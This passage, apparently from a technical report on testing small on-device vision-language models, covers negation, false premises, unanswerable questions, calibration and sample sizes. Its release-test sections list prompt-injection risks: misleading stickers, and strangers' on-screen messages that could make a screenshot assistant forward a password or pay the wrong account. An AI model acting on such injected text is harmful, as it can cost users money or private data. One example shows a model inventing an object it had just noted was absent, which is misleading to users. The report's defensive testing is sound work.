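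| Prior bias | plausible for such a scene, wrong for this image | 3 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Spatial error | wrong position, layout or count | 19 | 24 | 8 | 3 |
| Other | none of the above | 9 | 22 | 4 | 4 |

In captions, the small model more often left out an important object, while the larger one more often described an object wrongly. On VQAv2, the larger model gave more answers that would suit a typical scene, which Erol attributes to its stronger language backbone. The VQAv2 comparison rests on only 14 errors.

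GPT-4o was given the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, but not the image. It therefore couldn't check whether a missed object was prominent, or whether a wrong colour came from learned associations or from errors in visual perception. The scoring also penalised caution. When asked whether some boats were seaworthy, the larger model answered that the image alone wasn't enough to tell, and this counted as an error because the reference answer was "yes".

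### Asking what is missing from a picture

To test negation, Erol took 100 images per dataset that both models had got right and gave each model four new prompts about them. The table gives the percentage of replies that passed.

| Prompt | Passes if the reply | VQAv2, small | VQAv2, larger | COCO, small | COCO, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what is not depicted | omits the original answer | 94 | 47 | 100 | 97 |
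| Asks for something absent | omits the original answer | 99 | 56 | 100 | 99 |
| Asks if it is true that the original answer is not shown | has "no" near the start | 2 | 49 | 0 | 86 |
| Says the original answer is wrong and asks for the correct one | contains some other word | 39 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Both models started at 100 percent accuracy because Erol chose images they had got right. Across all four prompts, accuracy fell by 33.2 points for the small model and 20.8 for the larger one. The gap was widest on the third prompt, which asked whether it was true that something visible in the image was not shown. The small model wrongly answered yes on 100 percent of the COCO images, and the larger model on 14 percent.

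That one prompt accounts for the whole gap on COCO, since the models differ by at most 3 points on the other three. On VQAv2 the overall gap was 4.5 points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.19).

The fourth prompt contains a false premise because the original answer was correct, so a model fails if it repeats that answer and passes if it makes up a different one. Without this prompt, the overall gap shrinks from 12.5 points to 6.5, and the small model leads on VQAv2 by 65 percent to 51.

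Some of the other passes also mean little. On COCO, the original answer was apparently a whole caption, so a reply could fail the first two prompts only by repeating the caption. On VQAv2, many original answers are "yes" or "no", and asking whether "yes" is shown in an image makes no sense.

The small model's failure on the third prompt may have little to do with negation. A model that answers "yes" to every question would get the same result, and the study included no matching question to which "yes" was correct. Erol also notes that the small model may have struggled with a complicated sentence. Whatever the cause, a wrong "yes" would be dangerous if the shopper with the jar of hazelnut spread asked, "Is it true that there are no nuts in this?"

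The study can't show that size caused any of these differences, because the two models also differ in numerical precision and architecture. The smaller model has far fewer parameters than the models in current phones.

The study's blur test is even weaker evidence. On 100 images that both models had got right, blur lowered each model's accuracy by 3 points. It did not lower the accuracy of a 16-bit version of the larger model, and this difference is the 3-point quantization effect mentioned earlier. But because the test used only images the 4-bit version had got right, that version started at 100 percent and could only get worse, while the 16-bit version started at 97 percent and could also improve.

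### Negation in larger comparisons

In *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models from seven families on 7,379 questions, which they had rewritten so that the right and wrong answers swapped places. For example, "Who wrote this book?" became "Who did not write this book?", with the author and another person as the two options. The models scored 29.7 points lower on average than on the original questions. People scored 89 percent on a sample of 100 negated questions.

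Random guessing would score 50 percent, and several models did worse than that. This happens when a model answers the original question and ignores the "not". Suppose a model has accuracy *a* on the original questions and acts on the negation in a share *f* of cases. Its score on the negated questions is then

*s* = *fa* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *a*), which gives *f* = (*s* + *a* − 1) / (2*a* − 1).

The last column of the table is our estimate of *f* from the published scores. It is rough because it assumes a model that acts on the negation is as accurate as it was on the original question.

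| Model | Original questions (%) | Negated questions (%) | Acts on negation (%, estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-1B | 80.7 | 32.2 | 21 |
| Molmo-72B | 87.5 | 74.5 | 83 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 85.4 | 53.4 | 55 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 88.8 | 57.2 | 59 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 92.2 | 72.7 | 77 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.3 | 47.9 | 45 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 74.3 | 40.3 | 30 |
| Cambrian-8B | 83.8 | 55.7 | 58 |
| Cambrian-13B | 83.6 | 50.3 | 50 |
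| Cambrian-34B | 87.4 | 59.9 | 63 |

The 72B models did much better than the small ones. Between 2B and 13B, the pattern is less regular. Zhang and colleagues see a hint of a U-shape, with scores falling and then rising as size increases. They suggest that a mid-sized model is better at the original question but still ignores the "not", so it picks the wrong option more reliably. That can't explain much of the dip in LLaVA or Cambrian, where accuracy on the original questions changed by a point or less between the two smaller sizes. We estimate that the 13B models acted on the negation less often than the smaller ones.

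The effect of model size is even less regular in *CXR-ContraBench* (2026), which asks about findings that are absent from chest X-rays and offers negated statements among the answers. On one set of images, MedGemma, Google's medical model, scored 24.1 percent at 4B and 31.2 percent at 27B. On another, its score fell from 70.5 percent at 4B to 15.3 percent at 27B. GPT-4o scored 2.2 percent on the first set and 16.2 percent on the second.

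Text-only models have similar trouble. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports that models changed a correct answer in only 28.9 to 62.6 percent of cases when the question was negated. According to *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), six text models were sensitive to the negation in more than 95 percent of cases but still chose the right answer much less often than on positive prompts. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that a model missed the word "not", which is what Erol suspects SmolVLM2 did.

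### Invented objects

A question can also assume that something is in the picture when it isn't. *PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests this with four questions about each of 258 photos. For a photo of a man with a newspaper, it checks whether the model confirms the newspaper, denies that there is a magazine, and challenges the question when asked where an unrelated absent object, such as a television, is. The hardest question asks whether the magazine is in the upper or lower half of the image. The table gives accuracy in percent.

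| Model | Confirms real object | Denies lookalike | Objects to unrelated object | Objects to lookalike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 96.5 | 62.8 | 19.4 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 95.0 | 75.6 | 44.2 | 19.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.8 | 67.1 | 60.1 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 98.5 | 80.6 | 81.4 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.7 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, thinking | 96.1 | 84.1 | 87.2 | 40.3 |
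| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking | 98.1 | 83.0 | 82.2 | 44.2 |

The Gemma results are the clearest evidence here that a small backbone can make this failure worse, because the three sizes share a vision encoder. All three recognised real objects almost perfectly, yet the 4B model accepted the false premise about an unrelated object four times out of five. When the premise named a lookalike, the 4B model rejected it on only 5 of the 258 photos. An independent judge model gave almost the same scores. But in Qwen3-VL, the 8B and 32B models tied on the hardest question, and both did much better than Gemma's largest.

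Thinking lowered average accuracy on the hardest question from 60.9 to 40.2 percent across five models. In one example, a model correctly wrote in its reasoning that the photo showed no license plate, then wrote "But I have to answer the question" and placed the plate to the right of a street sign. More than two thirds of the thinking models' errors on this question came from photos where the same model had answered that the object was absent when asked directly.

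### Refusing to guess

Sometimes the photo shows the object but doesn't contain the answer. *MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) put 12,158 unanswerable questions to 28 models. On average, the models refused only 21.3 percent of them. Size was only weakly related to refusal (a correlation of 0.46). The small Phi-3.5-Vision refused 30.0 percent, while the 72B reasoning model QVQ refused 7.4 percent. Llama 3.2 Vision 90B refused most often, at 55.3 percent, but gave the worst reasons.

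The test probably understates the benefit of size because Zhu and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of five strong models, including QVQ and the 90B Llama, had tried to answer. Also, about a third of the questions are subjective or philosophical, and a thoughtful reply to these may serve the user better than a refusal.

Poor images can make models less likely to refuse. When Zhu and colleagues added noise to 250 of the images, five models from two families, including Qwen2.5-VL-3B, generally refused less often. Reducing the contrast had mixed effects. But in the phone trade-in test, Qwen2.5-VL-3B often declined to judge blurred photos, so a developer can't assume that a bad photo will make a model either more or less cautious.

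Training can make even small models refuse far more often. InternVL2.5-2B refused 14.3 percent of the unanswerable questions, about the same share as the 8B version. After training on pairs of honest and dishonest answers, it refused 89.5 percent, and its MMMU score hardly changed. *Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) also reports that targeted training helped models recognise false premises.

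A high refusal rate can be misleading. In *VisionTrap* (2025), LLaVA correctly labelled 97 percent of unanswerable questions but also marked almost all the answerable ones as unanswerable, so such a model would be useless in an app.

### Small models as factory inspectors

*RobustMAD* (Arunan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models that a factory could run on site to inspect products. Six of them have 3 or 4 billion parameters, about the size a phone can run, and few other robustness studies focus on models of this size. The test uses 410 photos of items such as cables, pills and circuit boards, with 4,510 multiple-choice and 7,380 open questions.

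An unanswerable question might require the model to name the colours of a fire extinguisher when the photo shows a bottle. The researchers also repeated every question after adding motion blur to half the photos and darkening the rest. The table gives multiple-choice accuracy in percent.

| Model | Parameters | Unanswerable, original | Unanswerable, degraded | All questions, original | All questions, degraded |
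|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3B | 64.4 | 62.9 | 75.3 | 73.4 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 4B | 50.3 | 48.7 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
| InternVL2-4B | 4B | 59.8 | 59.5 | 63.5 | 61.3 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 4B | 64.4 | 63.8 | 72.7 | 70.4 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.0 | 4B | 58.6 | 59.9 | 76.7 | 75.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4B | 86.0 | 84.0 | 88.3 | 86.1 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 6B | 54.8 | 52.4 | 73.0 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8B | 82.5 | 81.0 | 86.2 | 83.2 |
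| MiniCPM-V 4.5, thinking | 8B | 85.5 | 83.9 | 88.5 | 85.9 |
| GPT-5 Nano | not stated | 76.3 | 75.5 | 82.3 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | not stated | 97.1 | 96.2 | 93.8 | 93.0 |

Five of the six small models got fewer than two thirds of the unanswerable questions right. The sixth, Qwen3-VL-4B, outscored Qwen3-VL-8B and GPT-5 Nano. InternVL3.5-4B has the same language backbone but scored 22 points lower, so Arunan and colleagues credit Qwen's vision design and training. Phi-3.5-Vision, which refused more often than average in *MoHoBench*, was the weakest here.

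Blur and darkness lowered the small models' overall scores by 0.8 to 2.4 points and the three 6B to 8B models' scores by 2.5 to 3.0 points. Here too, the small models did not lose more than the 6B to 8B models. Gemini 3 Flash lost 0.7 points.

The multiple-choice scores probably overstate the models' ability. In the researchers' template question about a fire extinguisher, only the correct option states that there isn't one, so a model could pick it from the wording. GPT-5 also graded the models' free-form answers from 1 to 5, with 3 as a pass. On unanswerable questions, Qwen3-VL-4B averaged about 3.0, GPT-5 Nano about 2.2 and Gemini 3 Flash about 3.7. Human experts agreed with 93.8 percent of a sample of GPT-5's grades, although they saw each grade before judging it.

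A leading question could mislead even the best small model. It described exposed, frayed copper wires when asked neutrally whether a cable had defects, but described the insulation as intact when asked to confirm that there were no major defects.

### Measuring confidence

An app could catch some of these errors if the model's confidence were lower when it was wrong. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, a tester sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

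ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model reads 100 receipts. On 60 of them, its average confidence is 90 percent and it gets 45 right, so its accuracy is 75 percent and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15. On the other 40, its average confidence is 50 percent and it gets 24 right, so its accuracy is 60 percent and the gap is 0.10. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its share of the receipts, which gives 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0.

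Erol computed confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in its answer. Averaged over VQAv2 and COCO, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.329 for SmolVLM2 and 0.265 for the larger Qwen model. SmolVLM2 was better calibrated than Qwen on VQAv2 (0.228 against 0.443) but much worse on COCO (0.431 against 0.087).

The small model's COCO result is hard to interpret. The model was underconfident, with confidence mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 and accuracy above 90 percent. But a caption can be worded well in many ways, which lowers the probability of each word, and the lenient scoring inflates accuracy. Both would increase the measured calibration error even if the model judged its captions well.

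### When confidence can decide what goes to a server

An app could let the phone's model answer when its confidence is above a threshold and send the other questions to a server. A low ECE doesn't guarantee that this will work. A model that is right 55 percent of the time and always reports 55 percent confidence has an ECE of 0, but its confidence can't be used to choose which questions to send. For the threshold to work, the model must report higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones, though the confidence values themselves can be too high or too low.

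Erol's results for SmolVLM2 on VQAv2 show how little a weak confidence signal improves accuracy. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, the phone would keep 546 of the 2,000 questions and get 56 percent of them right. It would send the other 1,454 to a server, although it had already answered 45 percent of them correctly. If the server got 80 percent of whatever it received right, overall accuracy would be 73.4 percent. Sending the same number of questions at random would give 71.2 percent, so the confidence signal would add only about 2 points.

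Raising the threshold to 0.9 would increase accuracy to 72 percent on the questions the phone answers itself, but it would answer only 7 percent of questions. Researchers call this a trade-off between coverage, the share of questions a model answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) also mentions a method that uses the probabilities for the first token of an answer to predict whether the model should respond. With this method, an app could send a question on before the phone spends time writing an answer.

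A confidence threshold looks useless for the larger Qwen model. All 2,000 of its VQAv2 answers had confidence above 0.9, with an average of 0.999, and 44 percent were wrong. We would want this result checked before concluding that the model has no usable confidence scores. Its captions averaged 0.998, implausibly high for text that could be worded in many ways, and software that sharpens the probabilities before recording them could produce such values. Another reason for checking is that log-probabilities from a model of the same name varied enough to guide the attacker in the pixel attacks.

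Even with a good threshold, a server can't answer a question if the photo lacks the necessary information. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), three leading large models answered nearly all of the unanswerable questions when given ordinary prompts. A much stronger instruction to abstain raised one measure of correct refusals from 1 to 41 percent, which suggests that the models had some internal signal of uncertainty that ordinary prompts didn't elicit. Having several model agents check the answers also increased refusals but lowered accuracy on other questions.

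To catch false premises, an app could first ask the phone's model whether the object is in the photo. Gemma 3 4B said the lookalike object was absent in 62.8 percent of Wang and colleagues' photos when asked directly, but in only 1.9 percent when the question assumed it was present. The extra question needs only a one-word answer, but it would still miss more than a third of those lookalikes, and it would catch nothing if the model always said yes.

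## What product teams should test before release

A team can learn from published results which failures to look for, but not how often its own app will fail, because most results come from open models run on servers, with different prompts and photos from the app's. The table lists tests for the known failures. Most of these failures have been observed in experiments, but the tests and release questions are our recommendations.

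| Failure | Example input | Measure | Release question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing | A long receipt at full size and at the size the app sends | Accuracy drop | Can the model still read the total after the app shrinks the photo? |
| Orientation | The same receipt upright, sideways and upside down | Accuracy drop | Does the photo reach the model the right way up? |
| Blur and glare | A pill box photographed sharply, with a shaky hand and under a lamp | Accuracy drop; share of replies that ask for a new photo | Does the app guess the dose when it can't read it? |
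| Small print | The ingredients on a curved jar | Share of allergens reported | How often does an allergen go missing? |
| Unfamiliar objects | A kettle seen from below; a foreign brand of soup | Accuracy; share of answers that name a more common object | Does the app name the wrong product with confidence? |
| Misleading text in a scene | Nut spread with a "nut free" sticker, and the same jar with the sticker covered | Accuracy drop; attack success rate | Can a sticker change a safety answer? |
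| Misleading text on a screen | A stranger's message above the courier's own status | Share of answers or actions that follow the message | Can a stranger's words trigger an action? |
| Pixel perturbation | A forwarded picture, altered using an open encoder | Attack success rate, compared with random noise of the same strength | Does the attack survive the app's own resizing? |
| Counting and spatial relations | Seven boxes on two shelves | Share of exact counts; accuracy on left, right, above and below | Would the app send the user to the wrong box? |
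| Multi-step charts | "By how much did March exceed the average of January and February?" | Accuracy for each bar and for the final answer; visual gain; unfinished answers | Does the error come from reading or from calculating? |
| False premise | "Where is the magazine?" when there is only a newspaper | Share of false premises rejected; share of true ones rejected | Does the app invent the object? |
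| Unanswerable question | "When does this expire?" when the date is on the other side | Share declined; share of answerable questions declined | Does the app admit that the date isn't visible? |
| Changed answers after an update | Saved questions, before and after | Shares that go from right to wrong and from wrong to right | Which answers did the update break? |

Phones often save a photo sideways, with a tag recording which way is up. Apple lets developers pass this orientation along with the image, but an app that drops the tag may give the model a sideways image. The orientation test should include photos taken with the phone held in each position.

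The team should also test the platform's specialised tools for small print and barcodes. Apple's developer video *What’s new in image understanding* presents two such tools from its Vision framework: a text-recognition tool for very fine or dense text, and a barcode reader for QR codes, which some models have difficulty reading. The language model decides when to call these tools, so the test should record how often it fails to call one it needs. The Apple forum thread *Foundation Models, image input and locating things within an image* refers a developer to the same framework for locating objects.

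### Testing on the phone, with real photos

A team should test the quantized model on the phones its app supports, using photos taken with the app. Before a photo reaches the model, the phone may sharpen it, the app may compress it and the platform may shrink it. In the Apple forum thread *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning*, an Apple engineer says that the framework might resize an image before the model receives it, but doesn't say when or to what size. A model that can read small print in a server test could therefore fail to read it on the phone.

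A large image can also use up much of the prompt's token limit. The engineer puts the on-device model's limit at about 4,000 tokens, while sample code in Apple's *Foundation Modelフレームワークの新機能* prints 8,192. An app can read the limit from the phone, so the team should check its longest prompt and largest image on every supported device.

Teams should finalize the prompt before testing begins. According to Apple's *Prompting an on-device foundation model*, wording matters even more on a phone than on a server because the model is much smaller. Google's *Send custom requests with Gemini Nano direct model access* warns that custom prompts require more quality assurance than Google's ready-made functions. Google describes the ready-made image descriptions as generic and short, so they may leave out details a user needs, such as the flavour of a yogurt.

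We recommend testing on two sets of images. The first should be stored images altered by software, which allow controlled comparisons because software can change only the blur, whereas retaking a photo changes other things too. The second should be photos taken by real users, to check that the controlled results also hold for them.

In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) tested four models on an example of the second set: 1,859 photos of household products taken by blind and low-vision people. They counted an answer as correct only if it gave the right product, brand and variety. The table gives accuracy in percent.

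| Photo | Number of photos | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B, 4-bit | Molmo 72B, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 729 | 98.5 | 95.7 | 86.1 | 86.8 |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 49.7 | 51.7 |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 83.6 | 76.4 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1 | 87.3 | 70.9 | 34.5 |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3 | 66.7 | 36.0 | 18.7 |
| Blur, bad framing and rotation | 132 | 63.6 | 65.2 | 27.3 | 15.9 |
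| All photos with faults | 1,130 | 74.9 | 71.7 | 44.1 | 36.1 |

GPT-4.1 averaged 74.9 percent on faulty photos but scored 57.3 percent on those that were both blurred and rotated. A team should therefore report the score for the worst condition next to the average, and test combinations of faults as well as single ones. It should also give the number of photos behind each score, because the worst of many small groups can score badly by chance.

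Rotation did much more harm here than in the tests on everyday scenes and visual search, perhaps because these models had to read labels. But each row contains different photos, so some products may have been harder to recognise than others. None of the four models would fit on a phone. Garg and colleagues also tried smaller versions of Llama and Molmo, with 11 and 7 billion parameters, but the large 4-bit versions did better.

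The dataset includes only photos in which people could identify the product. A release test should also include photos that nobody can read, where the model should ask for another photo or decline to answer.

### The same question under several conditions

Teams should test the phone's model on each question with the clean image, with the changed image and with no image. They should also give a large model the same inputs. A person should check that the changed image still contains the answer, and update the answer key if the change makes a different answer correct, as mirroring can.

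In the earlier receipt example, the model read 80 of 100 totals correctly from sharp images and 62 from blurred ones. Suppose that was the phone's model, and that it guesses 2 totals correctly with no image. Suppose also that a large model reads 96 totals correctly from the sharp images and 91 from the blurred ones.

The phone's model lost 18 points, or 23 percent of its visual gain. The large model lost only 5, so most of the blurred totals were still legible, and using a better model or sending the photo to a server could recover many of the totals the phone's model missed. If the large model had dropped to 65, a clearer photo would be more likely to help.

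When a team compares the phone's model with a larger model on a server, both have to receive the same resized image. If the server model gets the original photo and the phone model gets a smaller copy, a difference in their answers could come from either the model or the resolution. Running the server model on both versions separates the two effects. If it can read the original but not the smaller copy, the app's resizing is removing detail that the user needs.

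Garg and colleagues had people grade all 7,436 answers because a language model might accept a near miss, such as "Diet Coke" for Coke Zero. A smaller team can have a model grade the answers first, but we recommend that a person check those where an error could hurt someone, plus a random sample of the rest.

### How many images are enough?

Testing both versions on the same images is efficient, because only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in accuracy. Here, these are called flips. Let *d* be the share of questions that flip and *δ* the accuracy drop, both as fractions. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of pairs needed, which for right-or-wrong scoring becomes

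*n* = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (*d* − *δ*²) / *δ*²

The first number sets the significance level at 5 percent, so if there were no real difference, the test would still indicate one about 5 percent of the time. The second sets the power at 80 percent, so the test would detect a real drop of size *δ* four times out of five.

If 10 percent of answers flip and the net loss is 3 points, then *d* = 0.10 and *δ* = 0.03:

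*n* = 7.85 × (0.10 − 0.0009) / 0.0009 ≈ 864

The team needs about 870 paired images, according to a common variant of the formula. It would expect the answer to flip on about 87 of them, roughly 57 from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right.

With 100 images, a team would expect only ten flips, meaning answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The standard test for such data, McNemar's test, checks whether the split between the two directions is more uneven than chance would explain. With ten flips, an exact version of the test finds a significant difference only if at least nine go the same way. If the true loss is 3 points, that happens only about 9 percent of the time, so a 100-image check is very likely to miss it. A check of this size can reliably detect only drops of about 9 points or more.

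The assumptions in this example are realistic. When Sun and colleagues compressed the small Qwen2-VL model to 4 bits with AWQ, 7.4 percent of its answers went from right to wrong, and the net loss was 2.6 points. If each answer was scored as either right or wrong, about 12 percent must have changed in one direction or the other. Detecting a 2.6-point loss would then take around 1,400 pairs.

The number of images needed grows roughly in proportion to the share of flips, so at 20 percent the team would need about 1,740. It also rises sharply as the loss to be detected gets smaller. At 10 percent flips, about 310 pairs are enough to detect a 5-point loss, but a 1-point loss takes more than 7,800. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compared two methods for choosing video frames on 200 questions, of which 35 flipped, and the smallest difference the test could reliably detect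 was 8.3 points.

Online calculators can underestimate how many pairs a comparison needs. In Kotawala's example, comparing accuracies of 65 and 60 percent takes 1,028 pairs, but three of the five formulas and tools he checked lead to 515 if the user adjusts for pairing with a common shortcut.

The calculation also assumes that the images are independent. If a team takes ten photos of each of 87 jars, a model that can't read one label may fail on all ten photos of that jar, so the set contains less information than single photos of 870 different products would. In Kotawala's reanalysis of a text benchmark, accounting for the subject of each question raised the number of unsettled comparisons between neighbouring models from 4 to 6 out of 9.

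If a team runs 13 independent tests at the 5 percent level and no real differences exist, it has about an even chance of getting at least one false alarm. We recommend choosing two or three tests in advance that can block the release, running those on the full number of images, and using the others to look for problems to investigate.

The team should report the range of plausible losses, because a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the app is safe to release. With 870 pairs and 10 percent of them flipping, the 95 percent margin is about 2 points either way, so an observed loss of 1 point could reflect anything from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 3.

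Rare but serious errors need a different calculation. If an assistant makes no wrong payments in *n* independent trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. After 300 such trials, it could still be about 1 in 100, which is far too high for a banking app.

### Catching changes after an update

The model can change even if the team doesn't change its app. Apple's *Foundation Models updates* (2026) lists new on-device models in iOS 26.4 and iOS 27 and tells developers to retest their prompts on each. An Apple engineer says on a forum that an app can't keep the old version or detect which one is running.

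Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* advises developers to record the old model's answers before a model update, because the old model is available for comparison only during the beta programme. We would save the image as the app sent it, the prompt, the answer, the phone model and the operating system version. Some users will update late, so the team may have to support both models for months.

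Before the update, the team should run the old model twice on the same questions. Language models often choose words with some randomness, so a few answers may flip even without an update. If 4 percent flip between two runs of the old model and 10 percent flip after the update, the update probably didn't cause all of the flips in that 10 percent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula that includes the number of answers drawn per question, so a team can check whether repeating questions would help more than collecting new ones.

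Apple offers an Evaluations framework for such tests. In a video introducing it, Apple says the framework helps teams build datasets, calculate scores and use models as judges. Teams can use it to repeat a comparison after each update, but they still have to supply representative photos and correct answers.

### Which tests matter most for two products

Teams rarely have time to run every test at full size. A rough way to rank them is to estimate

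serious harms = uses affected × error rate × share of errors that cause serious harm

Suppose blind users send a photo describer 10,000 photos, of which 3,000 are blurred or badly framed. If the model gets 40 percent of those wrong and one error in 200 causes serious harm, poor photos cause six serious harms. Suppose also that two photos contain a sticker meant to mislead the model, half of these photos fool it, and one in ten of the resulting errors causes serious harm. Stickers then cause an average of 0.1 serious harms. These numbers are invented, but even if they were far off, poor photos would still cause more serious harm than stickers.

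Past frequency can underestimate the risk of deliberate attacks on a screenshot assistant, because someone who finds a message that makes the assistant forward a password can send it to thousands of people the next day. For attacks that could trigger a serious action, we would assume that somebody will try them, and we would rank each test by how much harm the attack could do and how often it works.

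The table gives our ranking for the two products.

| Test | Photo describer for blind users | Assistant that acts on screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Blur, glare and framing | High: common, and the user may not be able to tell | Low: screenshots are sharp |
| Small print | High: medicines and allergens | High: resizing can blur amounts and names |
| Unanswerable questions | High: the label may face away from the camera | Medium: the answer may be further down the page |
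| False premises | Medium: the user may be wrong about what is in view | High: the user may ask it to cancel a booking that isn't there |
| Misleading text | Medium: rare, but dangerous on food and medicine | High: strangers can put words on the screen |
| Spatial relations | Medium: the user may reach for the wrong item | High: the assistant may tap the wrong button |
| Pixel perturbations | Low for live photos | Medium: messages and adverts can contain altered images |
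| Changed answers after an update | High | High |

The ranking for the describer draws on accessibility research. Of the 86 blind and low-vision people Garg and colleagues surveyed, 69 percent said they mostly or almost always relied on AI alone to read food labels, and more than 45 percent did so for medicine labels. More than half said they rarely or never asked a sighted person to check the result. One respondent's app identified canned pears as peaches, which her husband is very allergic to.

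*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026) reports a diary study in which blind and low-vision people asked an app about text more often than anything else. These questions also had the highest error rate. Of 156 such questions, the app answered 64 correctly or partly correctly and 54 incorrectly or partly incorrectly. When the text was unreadable, the app still tried to answer and sounded confident.

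A single accuracy score would not distinguish a misread label from a failure to mention that the photo is blurred. *VIABLE* (2026), a benchmark for judging answers given to visually impaired users, uses 11 failure categories, including misread text, omitted visual evidence, unsafe advice and definite answers about unclear images. A team could use similar categories to decide which errors should block a release.

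For the screenshot assistant, the team should score actions as well as answers, using test accounts that can't send real money or messages. If the user says "Pay the electricity bill" and a message on the screen contains different bank details, the assistant may describe the screen correctly and still pay the wrong account. The test should record whether the assistant chose the right action, recipient and amount.

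An Apple engineer says the framework makes the arguments a model passes to a tool, such as the recipient and amount of a payment, follow the format the developer defined, but the values can still be wrong. In the same thread, a developer who doesn't appear to speak for Apple advises checking the arguments in the app's own code before acting on them. We agree, and would compare the recipient with the user's saved payees instead of trusting an account number the model read from the screen.

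### What the app should do when it can't rely on an answer

The natural response to blur, glare or a label half out of view is to ask for a new photo. In *Say It My Way* (2026), a study of blind people using a question-answering system, sending more images resolved 66 percent of cases where information was missing or inaccessible. But one participant tried many angles and distances without ever getting a clear picture.

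Retaking photos also takes time. In Garg and colleagues' survey, 63 percent of respondents said they usually needed two or three photos, and nearly half said it took two to four minutes to get the information they wanted. Only six of the 86 respondents felt very or extremely confident that they knew why a photo wasn't good enough. A message such as "The left side of the label is missing. Move the phone to the left" is therefore more useful than "The photo is unclear".

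Repeated requests for a new photo may not help users who have a tremor or can't easily turn the phone. Garg and colleagues argue that developers should improve the models first instead of leaving the work to users. We would ask for a new photo at most twice and then offer an alternative. The team should measure how often the new photo leads to a correct answer and how often the app rejects a photo that was already good enough.

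Declining to answer is better when another photo won't help or a wrong answer could be dangerous, but it leaves the user without help on a question the model might have answered correctly. Telling the model to decline when unsure isn't enough. Garg and colleagues cite earlier work in which the best such prompt reached an accuracy of only 0.78 on questions about similarly poor images.

An app can also give a partial answer. For the respondent with the allergic husband, "This is canned fruit, but I can't read which kind" would have been safer than "peaches" and more useful than no answer. Garg and colleagues recommend research on partial answers but didn't test them.

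Sending the question to a server makes sense when the photo contains the answer but the phone's model can't extract it. Apple's *Foundation Models* recommends Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system, or another provider's model when an app needs more reasoning or a longer prompt. The team's comparison with a large model shows how many errors a server could fix. Even GPT-4.1 failed on 43 percent of the photos that were both blurred and rotated, so sending a bad photo to a server won't always help.

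A photo sent to the cloud may show a prescription, a bank balance or somebody else's messages, including things a blind user doesn't know are in view. Apple describes Private Cloud Compute as fully private, but other providers have their own terms for storing and using images. We recommend asking users before the first photo is sent, letting them turn the feature off, and sending only the relevant part of the image when the app can identify it. Users who refuse should still get an "I can't read this" message from the phone.

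Confirmation is useful before an assistant does something hard to reverse, such as making a payment or deleting a message. The request should include the action, the recipient and the amount, along with the source of each. For example, a user who meant to pay the electricity company could spot the mistake in "Pay 45 euros to the account in Anna's message?" but not in "Continue?"

A photo describer can't rely on confirmation in the same way, because a user who can't see the label can't answer "Is this the peach can?" With an assistant, people may approve requests without reading them if it asks too often, so we would reserve confirmation for actions that cost money, share private information or can't be undone. The team should test confirmation with real users by including some wrong actions and counting how many they approve.
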